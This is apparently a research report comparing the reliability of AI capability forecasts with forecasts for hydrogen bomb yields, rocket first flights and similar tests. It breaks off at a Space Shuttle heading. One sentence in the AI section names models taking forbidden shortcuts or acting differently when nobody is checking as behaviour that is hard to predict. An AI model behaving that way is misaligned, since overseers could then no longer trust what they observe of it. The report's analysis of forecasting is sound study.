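# How often experts mispredict first-of-a-kind tests, and what that means for large AI training runs

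## What is predicted before a test, and what counts as a bad miss

A capability forecast is a prediction of what an AI model will be able to do, which a developer writes down before building the model. Large models are expensive, and a forecast helps a company judge whether one will be worth the money. It also gives the company time to prepare safeguards for abilities that could do harm. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a sense of a model's capabilities before training "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment". *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) quotes this passage as a reason to study capability forecasting.

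A training run is the complete process of producing an AI model. Before a large one, the developer wants to know what the model will be able to do and how wrong that forecast could be. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company's large training runs "are experiments, and we are sometimes surprised by their results". "Sometimes" could mean one run in three or one in a hundred, and a safety plan that suits one of those rates would be reckless or wasteful at the other. AI has a short record of forecasts to compare with results. Weapons testing, rocketry, fusion research and medicine have longer records of what specialists expected before they tried something new.

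### What goes into a training run and what comes out

In pretraining, the first stage of a training run, the model works through a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) to predict each next token, a word or fragment of a word. This takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the approximation that Schaeffer and colleagues use. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens, so it can predict the total computation fairly well before the run.

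Post-training covers the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a usable one. They include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This can take many thousands of steps, as Microsoft AI (2026) describes for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that post-training methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining.

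The easiest output to forecast is pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in text kept out of training, so lower is better. It is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely continuations. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

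Developers forecast the loss itself with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates computing power, model size or data to loss or performance. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler letters is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. The developer trains a series of small models, estimates the five constants (E, A, B, a and b) from their losses, and puts the planned model's size and amount of data into the formula to predict its loss.

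A model's task performance, either on benchmarks or in practice, matters more to customers and safety teams than its loss, and it is much harder to forecast from small runs. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) was an early paper to describe models as having predictable loss but unpredictable specific capabilities. Part of the difficulty comes from how tests turn probabilities into scores. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the score on a multiple-choice question depends on how much probability the model puts on the particular wrong answers as well as on the right one, but a forecast of the loss doesn't include the wrong answers.

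Forecasts of the loss also miss the effect of post-training, because the loss is measured before post-training begins. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 share a loss near 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have predicted that gap. The blogger thezvi draws a similar lesson in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), using OpenAI's published figures, in which pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

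The same ordering appears when forecasters see the start of a run first. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and statistical methods on 682 real training runs, giving them the first 20% of each run and asking them to predict the rest. Each forecast's score was the share of error it removed compared with repeating the last observed value, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast. The best forecaster scored 0.66 on smooth loss curves and 0.43 on the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning. No forecaster reliably identified in advance which runs would fail.

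A model's behaviour is hard to extrapolate because there is no agreed way to put a number on it. Behaviour here includes whether the model follows instructions, takes forbidden shortcuts, or acts as its developer intended when nobody is checking. Pachocki adds that models increasingly work in situations unlike those of their training, where developers find it hard to be sure how they will act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that new capabilities and behaviour are often difficult to predict, "even for developers". It also warns that benchmark results alone don't reliably show how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, so even a correct forecast of a benchmark score can leave open whether the model is safe.

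### What makes a test the first of its kind

A first-of-a-kind test uses a design, fuel, scale or method that nobody has tried before. Most large training runs fit this definition, and they can be new in several ways at once. Repeating a known training recipe with a different random starting point would not count.

The most obvious way a large run is new is its scale, since a developer usually starts one to go beyond earlier runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and reserved a size of 268 million parameters for the final test, about eight times larger than any model in the fit. They found that the laws exist even at small sizes, but that extrapolation compounds small errors. A developer who extrapolates further than others have checked is trusting the formula in an untested regime, where no one has compared its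 predictions with results.

Changing the pretraining data can make a forecast wrong even when scale stays the same. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models pretrained on two public text collections, C4 and RedPajama. Which collection looked better on CoQA, a question-answering benchmark, depended on whether they computed the loss on ordinary web pages or on computer code. The rule that models with equal loss have equal capabilities holds up well in other work, but only when the pretraining data stay fixed.

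Gains from a new training method are even harder to predict, because earlier runs may provide no data on it. Pachocki recalls that OpenAI got its first convincing evidence that it could scale up the training of reasoning models from a research project called RLSlow, in mid-2023. Before then, a forecast based on pretraining runs could not have included the gain from this kind of training.

The effect of a network's architecture, or layout, can change with its size. Researchers took years to settle where to put the normalization layers, which keep a network's signals within a workable range. Lourie and colleagues found that placing them before the main computations works better as models grow. Someone who compared placements at a single small size could easily have missed this.

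### Measuring the size of an error

Comparing a bomb with a language model requires a unitless measure of error. Factor error is the measured result divided by the predicted one. A factor error of 2 means the result was twice the prediction, and 0.5 means it was half.

Averaging the ratios of results to forecasts can mislead, though. If one result is twice the forecast and another is half of it, the ratios average to 1.25, which suggests that the forecaster tends to forecast too low, even though the two errors are the same size in opposite directions. Taking the base-2 logarithm of each ratio fixes this. The logarithm counts doublings, so the two errors become +1 and −1 and average to zero. The sign shows whether the result was above or below the forecast, which matters because the dangerous direction differs between fields. A rocket that delivers half the expected thrust is a failure, while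 an AI model with half the expected skill at breaking into computers is less dangerous than expected.

Many forecasters also state a range. Interval coverage is the share of results that fall inside these ranges. If forecasters are 90% confident in their ranges, about nine results in ten should fall inside. Zhao and colleagues asked for the 10%, 50% and 90% points of each forecast, which give a central guess and an 80% range, so even an ideal forecaster would see one result in five fall outside.

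Suppose a developer forecasts that a new model will solve 10 problems from a hard set, with a 90% range of 7 to 14, and the model solves 25. The factor error is 25/10 = 2.5, or 1.32 doublings upward. The result is also outside the range, at 1.8 times its upper end.

The range from 7 to 14 spans one doubling. If the developer's uncertainty followed a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, its standard deviation was about 0.3 doublings, and the result of 25 was more than four standard deviations above the middle of the range. The chance of a result that far above the forecast is below 1 in 100,000. It is much more likely that the range was too narrow, because the developer left out a real contribution to the result or used a method under conditions where nobody had checked it. Widened by the same factor in both directions, the range would have had to run from 4 to 25 to reach the result.

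However, a single result outside its range is weak evidence about a forecaster's habits. Coverage is only meaningful over a collection of forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent forecasts with 90% ranges will miss three or more of them about 7% of the time.

Factor error also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the quantity one chooses. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of the evaluation group METR fitted a trend to the losses of successive OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Someone who extended the older trend for one year from a hypothetical loss of 0.90 in February 2026 would forecast 0.878, whereas the new trend gives 0.744. The factor error is 0.85 for the level of the loss, which sounds harmless, but about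 7 for the year's improvement.

For loss, the level is clearly the less revealing measure. The Rupture Brief puts OpenAI's loss at about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began resolving open mathematical problems, so an enormous change in ability corresponds to a factor of 0.77 in loss. Percentage scores have a similar problem near 100%. If a model scores 95% when the forecast was 90%, the factor error is 1.06 for right answers and 0.5 for wrong ones. For quantities like these, the stated range is usually the better test.

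### Why a list of surprises is not a base rate

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group of similar cases, called the reference class. For example, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier project and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. Counting all 46 tasks prevents anyone from choosing only ten that make scaling laws look reliable, or only ten that make them look hopeless.

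It does not remove the choice of reference class. The 39% figure comes from one project's models and test formats. The same researchers compared ten of the tasks with results from a second project, and three showed a different trend. Results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, went up and down with scale in one project but followed a clean scaling law in the other.

Discussions of failed predictions tend to begin with famous cases, such as the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. These cases are good evidence that large errors happen, and often of why, but they can't show how often because a list of surprises leaves out the tests that went as expected. Twenty surprises would be a rate of 50% among 40 tests but 1% among 2,000. Published forecasts can also make errors look rarer than they are, since a developer has more reason to publish a forecast that came true than one that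 failed.

A surprise also needs a recorded prediction before it can count as a miss. In a comment on OpenAI's loss figures, quoted by thezvi, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. If he is right, that is a serious criticism of forecasting, but it doesn't add to the count of bad forecasts, because there is no predicted value to divide the result by.

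No reference class fits a large AI training run closely. Bombs, rockets and drugs differ from language models in almost every respect, except that in each case careful people committed to a prediction and then tried something new. That similarity may not be enough to justify the comparison, which is a reason to count each field separately and give the AI cases more weight, even though there are fewer of them.

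### The working criterion

In this report, a prediction is a bad miss if the result is more than twice or less than half the predicted value (a factor error above 2), or if the result falls outside the forecaster's stated range. The example above, with 25 problems solved against a forecast of 10, is a bad miss by both criteria.

Each test alone would overlook some bad misses. A forecaster who gives a range of 1 to 1,000 will almost never see a result outside it, but can still be wrong by a factor of 5. Forecasts of loss are almost never wrong by a factor of 2, though the result can easily fall outside a tight range. Even good forecasters will fail the range test on one in ten results if they state 90% ranges, and on one in five if they state 80% ranges, so misses by factor and misses by range need separate counts. Only the factor test applies to the many older predictions that gave a single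 number.

The threshold of 2 is a convention. More predictions would count as bad misses with a threshold of 1.5, and fewer with a threshold of 3. The base-rate estimate later in this report includes a check of how much the result depends on this choice.

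## Predicted and measured yields of early hydrogen bomb tests

Nuclear weapons tests are a convenient place to start counting mispredictions, because designers predicted each bomb's yield before the test and instruments measured it afterwards. Yield is the energy a bomb releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton (kt) is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton (Mt) is a million tons.

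### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It was the first shot of Operation Castle, a series meant to show that a hydrogen bomb could use a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, instead of the liquid deuterium used in an earlier test. The schedule for the series listed a predicted yield of 6 Mt for Bravo. The bomb produced 15 Mt, 2.5 times the prediction, and it remains the largest American nuclear explosion.

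Accounts of the Bravo forecast differ slightly. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts it at roughly 5 to 6 Mt, while Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, puts it at 6 to 7 Mt. Bravo is a bad miss by either account, since even a forecast of 7 Mt gives a factor error of 2.1.

The usual explanation is the lithium. This kind of bomb fuses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel contains deuterium from the start, but the tritium forms during the explosion, when neutrons strike the lithium. Natural lithium is a mixture of two isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. A neutron of any speed can split lithium-6 into helium and tritium, releasing energy. Bravo's lithium was 40% lithium-6, which the designers counted on for tritium. They expected the other 60%, the lithium-7, to be more or less inert.

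Lithium-7 can also produce tritium, but splitting it takes about 2.5 million electronvolts per nucleus, more than a slow neutron carries. Neutrons from deuterium–tritium fusion carry about 14 million electronvolts. When one of them splits lithium-7, it produces helium, tritium and another neutron, which can cause further reactions. The forecasters had treated lithium-7 as nearly inert, but it made extra tritium, which raised the yield.

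It is less clear whether the designers overlooked this reaction or misjudged it. Lorna Arnold, in her history of the British hydrogen bomb, wrote that they had "ignored" lithium-7 and then sent a warning that reached the test site too late. In *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013), the historian Wellerstein told a reader who had quoted this passage that "ignored" can't be correct. He understood that the designers were unsure how well lithium-7 would burn and had planned a test fuelled with it well before Bravo, though they didn't expect good results. The original Castle schedule supports his account, because it includes a shot called Romeo, forecast at 4 Mt, whose lithium was more than 90% lithium-7. The schedule doesn't show how much the designers expected from the lithium-7, but they could hardly have planned such a test without thinking about it.

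A telegram from the time is stronger evidence that they knew the yield was uncertain. *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that Los Alamos calculated an upper limit on the yield at the request of the scientists running the test, and sent it to them on 18 February, eleven days before the shot. The limit was 15 Mt, the yield Bravo went on to produce, and the telegram described it as one "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". But Carson Mark, who headed theoretical design at Los Alamos, speculated that Bravo could "go big" by as much as 20%, which would have meant 7.2 Mt, less than half the actual yield.

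Bravo's yield was therefore far above the best estimate, but within the upper limit used for safety. The policy of the task force that ran the tests was to protect people against the maximum possible yield, and equipment only against the most probable one. William Ogle, who commanded its scientific group, had told planners to set aircraft distances by his upper limit, which was above 15 Mt. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented deaths from the explosion itself.

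### The separate error in the fallout forecast

The people Bravo harmed were much further away, and a correct yield forecast would probably not have saved them. They were exposed because of a separate mistake in predicting where the radioactive debris would go.

The planners had one comparable explosion to learn from, the 10.4 Mt Ivy Mike test of 1952. Afterwards researchers could account for only about 5% of its debris. The rest seemed to have stayed in the stratosphere, where it would spread out and lose most of its radioactivity before it came down. Wellerstein notes that Mike in fact produced a lot of contamination, but the planners missed it because the wind carried it over open sea and the only monitoring seems to have been on islands.

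For Bravo, the forecasters modelled the debris as a column 15 miles wide reaching the base of the stratosphere. Because they had little data on large surface explosions, they added three margins of safety. They counted significant fallout for 12 hours instead of 6, included particles down to 70 micrometres instead of 100, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. The forecast still showed the inhabited islands out of danger.

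All three margins enlarged the fallout footprint of the cloud's stem, which turned out to be a minor source. In the reconstruction that Kunkle and Ristvet find most convincing, about 90% of Bravo's fallout came from the wide head of the cloud and only 10% from the stem. The cloud rose into the stratosphere and was 75 miles across ten minutes after the explosion. Coarse grains of pulverised coral fell out quickly, and within five hours potentially lethal fallout was reaching the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away.

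Kunkle and a coauthor argue that Bravo would have contaminated the inhabited atolls even at its design yield. Their main evidence is the cloud from Union, a later Castle shot of about 7 Mt, which was 45 miles across after ten minutes and still growing. That cloud was much smaller than Bravo's, so the doses would presumably have been lower, and they accept that Bravo's high yield made the contamination worse. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which had made the failed yield forecast, and this is a reason to look for independent support for the argument.

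Months before the Castle Bravo test, scientists at the US Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory took the fallout pattern of a 1.1 kt surface test in Nevada and scaled it up to the expected yields of the Castle bombs. The scaled pattern put the inhabited atolls well clear of dangerous fallout. After the test, researchers scaled the same pattern to Bravo's true yield of 15 Mt and the atolls were still clear, so this model would have given the same false reassurance even with the correct yield.

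Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 island residents received excessive doses of radiation. The task force evacuated Rongerik, Rongelap and Utirik atolls, and the fallout also reached 28 Americans stationed on Rongerik. The 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Daigo Fukuryū Maru*, developed radiation sickness, and one of them died that September. Wellerstein writes that the Marshallese suffered great long-term harm, and that the contamination lasted much longer than the US Atomic Energy Commission had guessed. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes worldwide outrage and pressure to ban testing. According to Los Alamos, the outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

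### What the designers learned from Bravo

The planners revised their forecasts for all five remaining shots in the series. The table gives yields in megatons. Where a forecast was a range, the factor error uses its midpoint.

| Shot | Original forecast | Revised after Bravo | Result | Factor error (original) | Factor error (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 | – | 15 | 2.5 | – |
| Romeo | 4 | 8 | 11 | 2.75 | 1.4 |
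| Koon | 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Union | 3–4 | 5–10 | 6.9 | 1.97 | 0.92 |
| Yankee | – | 9.5 | 13.5 | – | 1.4 |
| Nectar | 1.8 | 1–3 | 1.7 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Yankee has no original forecast here because the schedule's 8 Mt figure was for a different, liquid-fuelled bomb, which Los Alamos withdrew after Bravo succeeded.

Three of the five shots missed their original forecasts by more than a factor of 2. Union missed by just under a factor of 2, and its yield was well outside the stated range. The revised forecasts were more accurate, with only one of the five shots after Bravo missing by more than a factor of 2. The planners had raised their forecasts for Romeo and Yankee, but both shots still yielded about 40% more than the revised figures.

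Koon was the miss, with a yield far below its forecast. After Bravo, the planners had raised that forecast by half, but the test yielded only a ninth of the original figure and about a fourteenth of the revised one. Koon's design let the lithium fuel heat up too early, which disrupted the conditions that fusion needs. The planners had learned from Bravo that their solid fuel could release more energy than they thought, but this did not help them predict whether a new design would work at all.

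Lithium-7 doesn't seem to fully explain even the yields that were higher than predicted. Only about 5% of Union's lithium was lithium-7, yet the bomb yielded nearly twice the midpoint of its originally predicted range. If the designers' only mistake had been about lithium-7, Union's yield should have been much closer to the first forecast.

This record has two limitations. The task force released the revised schedule on 14 April, after Romeo and Koon had taken place. The revised figures for those two shots are far from the measured yields, which suggests that they were forecast before the tests, but a document with an earlier date would be better evidence. The record also leaves out a probable failure. Kunkle and Ristvet write that Koon's result made it evident that a device in a later shot would not work as intended, so the task force cancelled that test.

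### Plumbbob and Hardtack

Plumbbob, a series of 29 tests in Nevada in 1957, is a better sample than Castle, which was very short and is remembered for its most surprising shot. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive lists every Plumbbob shot and gives a predicted yield for 26 of them. Five of the 26 were safety tests, which need separate treatment. The table shows the other 21, from the lowest factor error to the highest, with yields in kilotons.

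| Shot | Predicted | Measured | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lassen | 0.6 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 |
| Franklin | 2 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Charleston | under 50–100 | 12 | about 0.16 |
| Newton | 50–70 | 12 | 0.20 |
| Laplace | 1.5–2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Kepler | 11 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Priscilla | 40 | 37 | 0.93 |
| Smoky | 45–50 | 44 | 0.93 |
| Wheeler | 0.2 | 0.197 | 0.99 |
| John | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.00 |
| Hood | 60–80 | 74 | 1.06 |
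| Boltzmann | 11 | 12 | 1.09 |
| Fizeau | 8–10 | 11 | 1.22 |
| Wilson | 8 (2–12) | 10 | 1.25 |
| Stokes | 10–20 | 19 | 1.27 |
| Whitney | 15 | 19 | 1.27 |
| Diablo | 11–15 | 17 | 1.31 |
| Shasta | 11–15 | 17 | 1.31 |
| Morgan | 2–10 | 8 | 1.33 |
| Owens | 2–10 | 9.7 | 1.62 |
| Franklin Prime | 2 | 4.7 | 2.35 |

Five of the 21 shots (24%) missed their predicted yields by more than a factor of 2; four were too weak and one was too strong. The count is slightly uncertain. Charleston's forecast was only a vague upper bound, but the shot clearly failed because its second stage did not fire. Owens would be a sixth miss if its forecast were taken as the midpoint of the predicted range on a logarithmic scale, which is 4.5 kt instead of 6 kt.

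The bombs tended either to work roughly as their designers intended or to fail at some stage and produce very little. Fourteen of the yields were within about a third of the forecast, and the four worst were a fifth of the forecast or less. Among the shots that fell short, only Laplace was between these two groups. Someone who judged the uncertainty from the successful shots alone would have given almost no chance to a result like Lassen's, which was 1/1,200 of the forecast.

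Eleven of the forecasts gave both a lower and an upper bound, and six of those eleven results fell outside the range. Most of the misses were small. Smoky, for example, yielded 44 kt against a predicted range of 45 to 50 kt. It isn't clear how confident the designers were in these ranges, but ranges meant to contain 80% or 90% of results should miss far less often.

Two of the failed designs were revised and retested in the same series. Wheeler, a redesigned Lassen, had a forecast of 200 tons and yielded 197. Franklin Prime, a modified Franklin, yielded more than twice its forecast, after the original had yielded only 7% of its forecast. As with Koon, correcting for one surprise did not prevent a surprise in the other direction. Some Plumbbob shots were not the first of their kind. Priscilla, for example, used a stockpiled weapon of known yield. Excluding such shots would make the failure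 rate for new designs slightly higher.

Where the safety tests missed their forecasts, they released more energy than predicted, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The tests checked that a weapon would release almost no nuclear energy if its explosive went off by accident. Two of the five, Coulomb-A and Saturn, released none. Pascal-A was forecast to release the equivalent of one or two pounds of TNT, but Nuclear Weapon Archive calculates from fallout data that it released about 55 tons, some 50,000 times more. This ratio overstates the error because the forecast was so close to zero. Coulomb-B is harder to excuse, since it released 300 tons against a stated maximum of 20.

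The fifth safety test, Pascal-B, also released 300 tons, against a listed forecast of one or two pounds. But according to another account on the same website, the scientist in charge of containing the explosion expected a few hundred tons. The higher figure is more plausible because Pascal-B was nearly a copy of Pascal-A and came a month later, so the shot is best left out of any count. Some other forecasts in the list may also differ from what the people on site believed on the day.

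Fewer pairs of predicted and measured yields are available for Hardtack, the Pacific series of 1958. Butternut yielded 81 kt against a prediction of 105 kt. Tri-Valley CAREs' *Before After Above Ground Testing Was Banned LLNL* (2025) gives two more pairs, both for devices from the Livermore laboratory in California. Pine yielded 2 Mt against a forecast of 4 to 6 Mt, a bad miss by both criteria. Juniper yielded 65 kt, 8% above the top of its forecast range of 0.2 to 60 kt, even though the top of that range was 300 times the bottom. Yellowwood yielded 330 kt because its second stage fizzled, whereas a redesigned version later yielded 8.9 Mt. Yellowwood was plainly a failure, but it can't be counted without a predicted value.

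### Predictions in a mature field

American designers went on to gather data from more than 1,000 test explosions. According to the National Academies, the technology advanced rapidly for about 20 years, then plateaued in the 1970s and early 1980s as designs approached physical limits. If experience makes first tests predictable, designers should have been predicting them accurately by then.

Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, wrote that Livermore's success in predicting the yield of new devices in their first tests was "indeed high". They attributed this partly to experience, since designers either had long experience of testing or had their work reviewed by senior colleagues who did. Also, most new designs were conservative variations on established technology, and designers built extra margin into the first test of each variation. The high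 success rate therefore applies to tests that were new in only a limited way, and it would be a mistake to expect the same from a test like Bravo.

Performance sometimes fell short of predictions later, when designers trimmed those margins to fit a device to its intended weapon, added safety features or tested it under extreme conditions. One third of the weapon designs that entered the US stockpile after 1958 needed further nuclear tests to resolve problems, and nuclear testing had revealed the problem in three quarters of these cases. The laboratories had considered every one of these weapons reliable and adequately tested when it entered service.

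Miller and colleagues could not explain two of the shortfalls, even in hindsight and after allowing for the known differences between the development and production versions. These were in the W68, a warhead for the Poseidon submarine missile, and the W84, a warhead for a ground-launched cruise missile. Experienced designers had predicted the yields of the production weapons from their specifications, but the measured yields were lower. Miller and colleagues concluded that some production detail mattered that nobody had identified.

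All three held senior posts at Livermore and were arguing against further limits on nuclear testing, so they had good reason to stress the cases in which prediction had failed. Their statement that first-test predictions usually succeeded is more credible because it was inconvenient for their argument, and they had to explain to Congress why it didn't make testing unnecessary.

Several members of Congress had asked Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, to study the same question, and he reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, he reviewed the 14 designs that supporters of testing most often cited as problems and found that they had little if any relevance to the reliability of the 1987 stockpile. He thought that high confidence in the existing weapons was justified and that laboratories could remanufacture them reliably without explosive tests.

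Much of the disagreement is about whether the problem designs had just been tested too little. Kidder's side could treat their faults as fixable. A related Livermore paper, *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, concludes that the laboratories should identify any weapons in the stockpile that had not been thoroughly tested and take corrective action. Miller and colleagues answered that no nuclear weapon can be thoroughly tested, because nobody can try every condition and some important factors may be unknown in advance. The unexplained W68 and W84 results favour Miller and colleagues on this point. Kidder's case is stronger for weapons that the laboratories had already tested well and would rebuild without changes.

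In 1987, Miller and colleagues also predicted that without nuclear tests the laboratories could not keep the stockpile reliable in the long run, and that their expertise might start to fade within three to five years. The United States stopped testing in 1992. Miller later wrote in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that the country had retained confidence in its weapons since then without any test that produced nuclear yield. This counts against the 1987 forecast, but it doesn't settle how accurate the designers' yield predictions are, because there have been no new yields to compare them with.

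## First launches, fusion shots and first human doses

Rocket launches are public, so the record of first flights includes the uneventful successes as well as the explosions. However, most developers don't publish a forecast for a first flight. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* describes the first launch of the German company Isar Aerospace's Spectrum rocket in March 2025. The steering began to overcorrect after about 21 seconds, the safety system shut down the engines, and the rocket fell into the sea and exploded. The company's chief executive said the launch had "met all our expectations".

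If he meant it, the failed launch doesn't count as a failed forecast. A launch either works or doesn't, so it has no measured yield to divide by a predicted one. Only a stated probability of failure can be off by some factor, and checking that probability takes many launches.

### How often new rockets fail

Slingshot, which keeps a launch database, counted 40 new rockets that first flew between 2010 and March 2025. Eighteen of the 40 first flights failed (45%), as did 7 of 26 second flights (27%). Only 3 of the 43 third, fourth and fifth flights failed (7%). If first flights were no riskier than third to fifth flights, a gap this wide would appear by chance less than once in a thousand times.

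Part of the improvement comes from weak designs dropping out. Five of the 18 rockets that failed at first, including Spectrum, had not flown again when Slingshot made its table. Spectrum reached orbit in September 2026. The table omits some rockets that seem to qualify, such as China's Ceres-1 and Long March 8, so the percentages are approximate.

*Probability of infancy problems for space launch vehicles* (Guikema and Paté-Cornell, 2005) found lower failure rates, about a third of first flights and a quarter of second flights. Both rates were higher than those for the next three flights, but the differences were not statistically significant at the 95% level. The paper's Bayesian analysis, which estimates how likely each possible failure rate is, did suggest a real difference. The two methods gave different results because the samples were small. Even in Slingshot's data, the gap between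 first and second flights alone could easily be due to chance.

First flights do not seem to have become much safer over the decades. The Space Review counted the first attempts of each rocket family from Sputnik in 1957 to early 2006 and found 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures, a failure rate of 44%. A reply in The Space Review reasonably objected that the earliest rockets are a poor guide to modern ones, because almost nobody then knew how to build a launcher. But the failure rate since 2010 is almost the same, at 45%. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* had earlier reported signs of improvement, because half of all new rockets had failed on their first flights since 1990 but only three of ten since 2000. Ten flights were too few to establish a trend, and the improvement has not continued since 2010.

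One likely reason is that inexperienced developers keep entering the field. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and needs failure probabilities to protect people on the ground. Its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) compares early launches of new rockets worldwide from 1980 to 2002. Developers who had never launched successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18.

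The rate falls further if new versions of existing rockets count as new. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, treated a rocket as new if it had a significant modification, such as a different engine, upper stage or arrangement of boosters. Their list includes nine configurations of the Atlas 5. They included only rockets from developers that already had at least five successes. These rockets failed on 15 of their 151 first and second flights.

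For comparison, *Satellite statistics* on Jonathan's Space Pages lists 329 attempts to reach orbit in 2025, eight of which failed. Other tallies include as many as 13 failures, which is still only about 4%.

| Source of the count | Launches | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Early launches by new developers, 1980–2002 | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Slingshot | First flights of new rockets, 2010–2025 | 18 of 40 | 45% |
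| The Space Review | First flights of rocket families, 1957–2006 | 21 of 48 | 44% |
| FAA | Early launches by experienced developers, 1980–2002 | 5 of 18 | 28% |
| Cross and Vesely | First two flights of new rockets and variants, experienced developers, 1980–2017 | 15 of 151 | 10% |
| Jonathan's Space Pages | All orbital attempts, 2025 | 8 of 329 | 2% |

These rates, all from one industry, differ by a factor of 30 depending on who built the rocket and how new it was. The results for 2026 are in the middle of that range. Of 14 new rockets and new versions that first flew by early December, three failed and one partly succeeded. Those three were among only eight failures in all 286 orbital launches over the same period.

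### Why estimates for first flights are too low

Engineers usually estimate launch risk with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways the rocket could fail, estimate the probability of each and combine them. Cross and Vesely, who both worked for NASA, write that early flights have failed significantly more often than these assessments predicted. The assessments typically describe a mature rocket, after tests and flights have exposed most of its faults. They leave out or underestimate design errors, poor quality control and installation mistakes, which are common on a first flight. Faults that affect several parts at once are also easy to miss when nobody has tested the rocket as a whole.

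Cross and Vesely built their own estimate from the early failures. Six of the 15 happened when a stage or the nose fairing (the shell around the payload) should have separated, which is difficult to rehearse on the ground. They divided the number of failures of each kind of part by the number of such parts flown, and scaled the result to a hypothetical rocket with two stages, five liquid-fuelled engines and two solid-fuel boosters. The chance that at least one group of parts fails is

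P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where each p is the failure probability of one group, such as the upper-stage engines. For the hypothetical rocket this gives 0.134, or about 1 in 7.5. After ten flights without a failure, the estimate falls to 0.013, or 1 in 75. Anyone who used the mature figure for the first flight would underestimate the risk tenfold.

A developer can reduce the first-flight figure by using parts that have already flown. To allow for this, Cross and Vesely combine the two kinds of estimate:

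p = (1 − f)p₀ + f pₑ

Here p₀ is the estimate from a conventional assessment, pₑ is the early-flight estimate, and f runs from 0 for a fully proven part to 1 for an untried one. Cross and Vesely set f at 1 for a new fairing and at about 0.12 for an upper-stage engine with a good record on other rockets. With proven boosters and upper-stage engines, the risk for the whole rocket falls from 0.134 to about 0.09. Choosing f is partly a matter of judgement, and they warn that new technology can fail in ways that no earlier rocket has.

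The FAA's method adds a margin for small samples. For a rocket with fewer than two previous flights, the FAA suggests starting with the upper end of a 60% confidence interval around the failure rate of comparable launches. Five failures in 18 launches then give a starting estimate of about 40% instead of 28%, and 8 in 11 give about 86% instead of 73%.

### The Space Shuttle

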